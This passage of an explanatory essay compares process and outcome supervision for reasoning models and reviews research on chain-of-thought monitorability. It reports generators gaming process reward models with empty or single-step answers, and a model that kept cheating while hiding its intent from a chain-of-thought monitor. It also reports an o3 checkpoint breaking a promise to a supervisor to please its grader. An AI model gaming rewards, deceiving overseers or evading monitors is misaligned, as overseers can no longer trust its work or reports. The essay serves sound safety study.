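R1 showed that outcome rewards can work, but not how much more data they need. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied this mathematically. In their model, every step of a solution has a true reward. Process supervision reveals each of these rewards, while outcome supervision reveals only their sum. They fit a step-level reward model whose predictions add up to the observed totals, and prove that its error in estimating how well a new generator performs is at most of the order of

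H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) ÷ n)

Here H is the number of steps, n the number of solutions in the data, |R| the number of reward models under consideration and δ the permitted chance of failure. C measures how much more often the new generator takes any given step, in a given situation, than the generator that produced the data. Surprisingly, C compares single steps rather than whole solutions. A measure based on whole solutions can be exponentially larger, because a new generator can combine familiar steps into solutions that are rare in the data.

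Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. When the number of steps grows tenfold, keeping their bound constant takes a thousand times as many solutions, although real problems may need fewer. The theorem is consistent with both R1's success and Lightman's 2023 suggestion that an ORM might catch up with a PRM if it had much more data. It assumes that the total reward is the true sum of the step rewards, so it doesn't cover answer keys that give credit to flawed solutions that reach the right answer by luck.

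Jia and colleagues' other theorem, which applies to automatic labels, proves that rewarding the change in expected success is optimal, while rewarding expected success after the step can lead to worse choices. Suppose one step lowers the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 60%, and another raises it from 10% to 30%. If labels are based on the chance of success after the step, the first step gets the higher label even though it made a correct answer less likely.

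### How generators exploit PRMs

The 2023 experiment tested PRMs with best-of-N selection, a less demanding test than RL. In best-of-N, the generator is fixed, so the PRM can only overrate solutions that the generator already happens to write. RL changes the generator, which can then learn to write more of the solutions the PRM overrates. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the PRM's scores kept rising during training while the real success rate peaked and then fell.

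One weak point of process rewards is the number of steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that some generators learned to write a single enormous step, or no steps at all. Adding a reward for correct final answers helped, but a run that doubled the weight of the process rewards still collapsed.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) found similar failures with newer PRMs. A generator trained against a PRM that had been trained on step labels began writing empty or nonsensical responses that the PRM scored highly. With a PRM trained without step labels, the hacking started much later, and the generator eventually wrote one step and stopped. The researchers then trained another PRM on the PRM800K solutions, replacing the human labels with the unsupervised PRM's. This time the generator put its whole solution into one long step, which left the PRM no separate steps to score. The product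 score used in 2023 also slightly favoured solutions with fewer steps, but this did little harm when the PRM only ranked finished solutions.

PRMs remain useful as a supplement to answer checks. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two, adjusting step scores according to the outcome because PRMs can give fluent but wrong solutions high scores. When every attempt at a question fails, the step scores still separate better attempts from worse ones, which fills the gap in R1's method. *VeriGate* (2026) also assumes step feedback is useful and examines how to add it without losing the reliability of answer checks.

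### Proofs and MathGen's later work

Proofs have no final answer for a program to check, so DeepSeek returned to a learned judge. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier that looks for problems in a proof and a second check, called meta-verification, of whether those problems are real. Training rewards the generator for finding and fixing faults in its own proof before it finishes. As the proofs become harder to judge, DeepSeek spends more computation on verification and uses the results as new training labels, without human annotation. This addresses both of Lightman's 2023 problems, because the generator learns to use its ability to spot mistakes while it writes, and labels no longer depend on scarce experts.

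OpenAI's MathGen team also worked on proofs. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six IMO problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. It worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without the internet or other tools. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof and agreed on every verdict. Alex Wei, who led the effort with Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, described himself as a member of MathGen in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). The model gave no answer to the sixth problem, which Wei considered progress because earlier models tended to invent one.

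In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei said the team's early encouragement came from tasks that are hard to verify, whereas much previous RL had relied on rewards a program could check. Brown said the team avoided building a specialized system because such projects take years and solve only one task. They did not reveal how they graded proofs during training, so process supervision's role is as uncertain here as it is for o1. Neither interview mentions Lightman.

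The shortage of expert judges that Lightman described in 2023 now affects finished research. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced new results from the company's models, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how much computation certain logic problems require. OpenAI called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

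## The alignment argument and its later tests

Lightman and colleagues argued in 2023 that process supervision would make AI systems safer as well as more accurate. When people approve each step, the feedback directly rewards reasoning they endorse. A model that follows such reasoning is also more likely to write something a person can read and check. Outcome supervision uses results as a stand-in for good behaviour, a point the team credited to Ought's essay. In the worst case, a model learns to exploit the gap between results and good behaviour, and the team cited Uesato and colleagues, among others, on this risk.

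Safer training methods sometimes lower a model's performance. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax, and it gives developers competing to release the most capable model a reason to avoid those methods. On MATH, process supervision, which the team considered safer, also scored higher, so they said it had a negative alignment tax and hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, which Lightman co-wrote, limited the claim to "at least in the math domain" and said it was unknown how broadly the results would generalize.

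In his July 2023 talk, Lightman said only that process supervision might be an example of a negative alignment tax. He explained that people expect a tax because a model held to human methods can't cut corners to reach its goal. He said process supervision might become a powerful way to align increasingly capable models if the results held outside mathematics. Researchers had mostly studied mathematics because it comes with answer keys, while reasoning in philosophy or creative writing is much harder to evaluate.

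### What the experiment measured

The experiment measured how well reward models pick correct answers, not whether process supervision makes a model safer. The team deliberately left out the reinforcement learning stage, which would have trained the generator on the PRM's scores, so no model learned to follow steps that humans endorse. The announcement nevertheless says that process supervision "directly trains the model" to produce such a chain of thought. In his talk, Lightman similarly contrasted process supervision with end-to-end optimization, which he said often leads to reasoning that people can't interpret. Both descriptions fit the omitted reinforcement learning stage rather than the experiment.

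The solutions in the experiment were easy to read because of the generator's earlier fine-tuning, not because of the step labels. To test readability, researchers would train one generator on step rewards and another on final answers, then ask people to follow the reasoning of both. The concern about readability was reasonable, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero later mixed languages when it was trained on final answers.

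The team also didn't measure the models' honesty, resistance to misuse or tendency to exploit a flawed reward. The paper describes reaching a correct answer through incorrect reasoning as "misaligned behavior", so alignment in this setting means little more than correct mathematical reasoning.

### Objections and replies

Readers raised these problems when the announcement appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. One asked what alignment means when a model is solving a math problem, and what an unaligned chain of thought would look like. Another pointed out that the experiments were about capabilities and were connected to safety only by analogy. A commenter sarcastically professed shock that more laborious human feedback had produced a better result.

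The best reply is that the accuracy result was evidence that developers would have a reason to adopt process supervision. A safer method does little good if developers refuse to use it, and they are more likely to use one that also improves their models. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The essay argues that the leading labs adopted this method because it made their models more useful, and that it also made the models' outputs less toxic. But the reply only covers the incentive to use process supervision. Showing that process supervision makes models safer still requires separate evidence.

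The essay cites o1 as that evidence because o1 resisted attempts to bypass its safety rules much better than GPT-4o did. This assumes that OpenAI rewarded each step of o1's chain of thought. OpenAI has not said that it did, so the improvement can't be credited to process supervision.

Several commenters on the essay disputed what a negative tax means. One argued that alignment work could make AI more useful on average while safe advanced AI remained harder to build than dangerous AI. Another said an alignment method should be compared with other uses of the same money, so it still carries a tax if a lab could improve its models more cheaply in another way. By that definition, it is unclear whether the 2023 result shows a negative tax, because the PRM's human labels cost far more than the ORM's automatic ones.

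*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, another LessWrong essay, questions whether step feedback supervises a process. It describes an AI that alternates between thinking and printing a step. Each printed step is the outcome of thinking that nobody sees, so on this view process supervision is outcome supervision over shorter stretches of work.

The essay discusses a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, which differs from OpenAI's PRM and leaves much of the system's thinking hidden. People judge some of the system's proposed actions before it carries them out, and only those judgements are used to train it. Training therefore never rewards the system for the results of its actions. According to the essay, Karnofsky is right that this would stop training from gradually reinforcing small, unnoticed attempts to gain power. The system might still learn to make its proposals look better than they are,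 but Karnofsky considered that far less dangerous.

The essay still predicts a very large alignment tax for advanced AI, perhaps large enough to prevent the system from doing anything significant, though it adds that this may not apply to language models. The MATH experiment can't settle the disagreement because a written solution has no effects in the world for training to reinforce, so Karnofsky's safeguard would have had nothing to prevent.

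### Why OpenAI wanted to leave the chain of thought alone

OpenAI gave a different safety argument for readable reasoning when it announced o1 in September 2024. If a chain of thought is legible and faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reaches its answer, people can monitor it for warning signs such as an attempt to manipulate the user. OpenAI said this works only if the model is free to express its thoughts unaltered, so it could not train the chain of thought to comply with company policies or please users. It showed users a summary instead of the raw text, partly because it did not want them to see an unaligned chain of thought and partly for competitive advantage.

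The o1 policy nearly reverses the 2023 argument. Lightman and colleagues wanted to train models to reason in ways people approve of, whereas with o1 OpenAI values reasoning that training has not shaped to win approval.

The o1 announcement also says OpenAI integrated its policies into the chain of thought by teaching the model safety rules and how to reason about them. On a set of difficult harmful prompts, the share of safe responses rose from 71.4% for GPT-4o to 93.4% for o1-preview. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI taught o1 to consult the rules but did not penalize it for thoughts that broke them. The announcement does not explain how OpenAI kept these two kinds of training separate.

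Bowen Baker, a co-author of the 2023 paper, is the first author of OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which reports what happened when training penalised a model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. The team first had GPT-4o monitor a reasoning model of o1's class for reward hacking while that model trained on coding tasks. GPT-4o was a far more effective monitor when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions, because the chain of thought often spelled out the planned hack.

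The team then lowered the model's reward whenever its chain of thought triggered the monitor. The model cheated less and completed more tasks honestly. It still cheated sometimes, and the monitor missed almost all of these cases because the chain of thought no longer revealed its intent to cheat. The monitor could read only the chain of thought in these runs, so the result doesn't show how well it would have done if it had also seen the model's actions.

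This training also had a negative alignment tax by the standard Lightman and colleagues applied to process supervision, since it was meant to improve behaviour and it raised performance. But it also removed much of the evidence needed to find the remaining misbehaviour. Better performance is therefore weak evidence that training on a model's reasoning has made the model safer. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong optimization pressure on chains of thought. It urged extreme caution even with light pressure, because it is hard to tell when a model starts to hide its intent.

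### Rewarding correct steps and penalising bad thoughts

A PRM and a misbehaviour monitor both grade a model's reasoning, but a model can satisfy them in different ways. If a PRM marks down a false line of algebra, the straightforward remedy is to write a correct one, which is part of what the developer wants. If a monitor marks down a sentence about cheating, the model can give up the plan or just leave out the sentence. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought can't distinguish the two, so innocent-looking reasoning is only a sign of the behaviour the developer wants.

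The two policies still conflict to some extent. A reward for sound steps could discourage a model from writing down guesses, doubts and false starts, which may be useful to a monitor. Baker's team penalised only signs of misbehaviour, so their experiment does not show how much of this information a monitor would lose if models were rewarded for correct steps.

OpenAI's policy has also become broader. In the o1 announcement, OpenAI ruled out training the chain of thought for policy compliance or user preferences, which left room for rewarding correctness. In 2025, it advised against any strong pressure on the chain of thought. OpenAI later disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and said it still aimed to avoid grading them during RL. Using a PRM to reward a chain of thought would go against that aim.

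OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability from the accident but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

Developers could avoid much of the conflict by grading the written solution instead of the chain of thought. In the 2023 experiment these were the same text, but o1 reasons in a hidden chain of thought and then writes a separate answer. A PRM could score each step of the answer without scoring the hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) warns that indirect pressure could still make the chain of thought less informative, for example if a model learns to avoid lines of thought that tend to end in low-reward answers.

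### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI published those evaluations in December 2025 with a paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, including Baker. The paper defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is deceiving someone. The suite has 13 evaluations across 24 environments. Some change the model's situation and test whether a monitor can find evidence of the change in the chain of thought. Others use problems with only a few valid solution paths, which experts list in advance, and test whether a monitor can identify the path the model took. The rest test whether a monitor can predict a measurable property of the output, such as reward hacking.

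The tests with known solution paths are most similar to the 2023 work because they examine the steps of a mathematical argument. But they measure whether the chain of thought reveals those steps, while a PRM scores the steps for correctness.

OpenAI found that monitoring a model's chain of thought was much more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs in almost every setting. Models that thought for longer were usually easier to monitor. Monitorability was generally good, but it was very low on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily. In two large RL runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little, but this may not hold at much larger scales.

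The evaluations also found that a smaller model that thinks for longer can nearly match a larger one that thinks briefly. The smaller model's reasoning is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The 2023 result did not require developers to make this kind of tradeoff.

To explain why chains of thought are informative, OpenAI describes them as a private space where RL does not punish thoughts, and says training searches for the reasoning most useful for reaching a high-reward final answer. This suggests outcome rewards more clearly than the o1 announcement did, but OpenAI is describing reasoning models in general and does not specify o1's reward.

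The evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over their reasoning text, which should make it harder for them to hide things from a monitor. In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). But OpenAI's Astra model then scored lower than earlier models on the company's standard monitorability evaluations, according to its safety report, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*.

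Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had warned about such a decline a year earlier in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which called monitorability a fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI's chief scientist was a co-author, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that could make models harder to monitor: reasoning without a chain of thought, and controlling what the chain of thought contains. Base models that predict text better were also better at reasoning without a chain of thought, and some architectural changes also improved this ability. RL and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their chain of thought. OpenAI called its measures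 imperfect but concluded that its models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

So leaving chains of thought ungraded does not guarantee that they stay informative. Step labels cannot solve the problem either if a model does more of its reasoning without writing it down.

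Some training on chains of thought may make them easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. It uses neither human labels nor a monitor that the model could learn to fool. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had made less informative, including one trained against a monitor. The effect of grading a chain of thought therefore seems to depend on the grading criterion, so rewards for correct steps need to be tested separately.

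### Learning to please the grader

More direct evidence now supports the 2023 warning about exploitable proxies. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied whether RL teaches models to do whatever they believe their grader rewards, a tendency called reward-seeking. They could not detect it from behaviour alone, because a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one act the same way when the grader rewards what the developer intends.

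They therefore gave models false beliefs that set the grader against someone else. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain coding style and the developer prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the style:

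grader gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when the developer prefers it

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preferences. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how AI models behaved, so a model could not simply imitate behavior described in them. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to satisfy a known party's preferences. On short coding tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

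They then tested versions of o3 saved at different points in an RL run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training, while preferences between the other parties changed less. In a test of honesty, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when they said it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

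An ordinary honesty test could miss this problem. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so it could score well whenever it recognised an honesty test. Reading its reasoning would help only partly. In the reward-seeking evaluations, the early and late versions discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39–42%. These results come from coding tasks and from models without safety training, so they don't show how often the released o3 behaves this way.

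The study did not test step-level rewards, since its documents described a grader of finished code. But Højmark and colleagues count reward models as graders, and a PRM is a reward model. Process supervision rewards a model based on the PRM's judgement of each step instead of the final result, and the model can learn to target those judgements too. The generators that earned high PRM scores with empty answers or a single enormous step had already exploited such judgements, though this does not show that they represented the grader or reasoned about it.

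Step feedback could still reduce the problem if people can judge steps more reliably than results, as Ought's argument assumes. Researchers could test this with the grader-gap method by training one model on step rewards and another on final answers, then comparing how strongly each model's output favors its grader's judgment.
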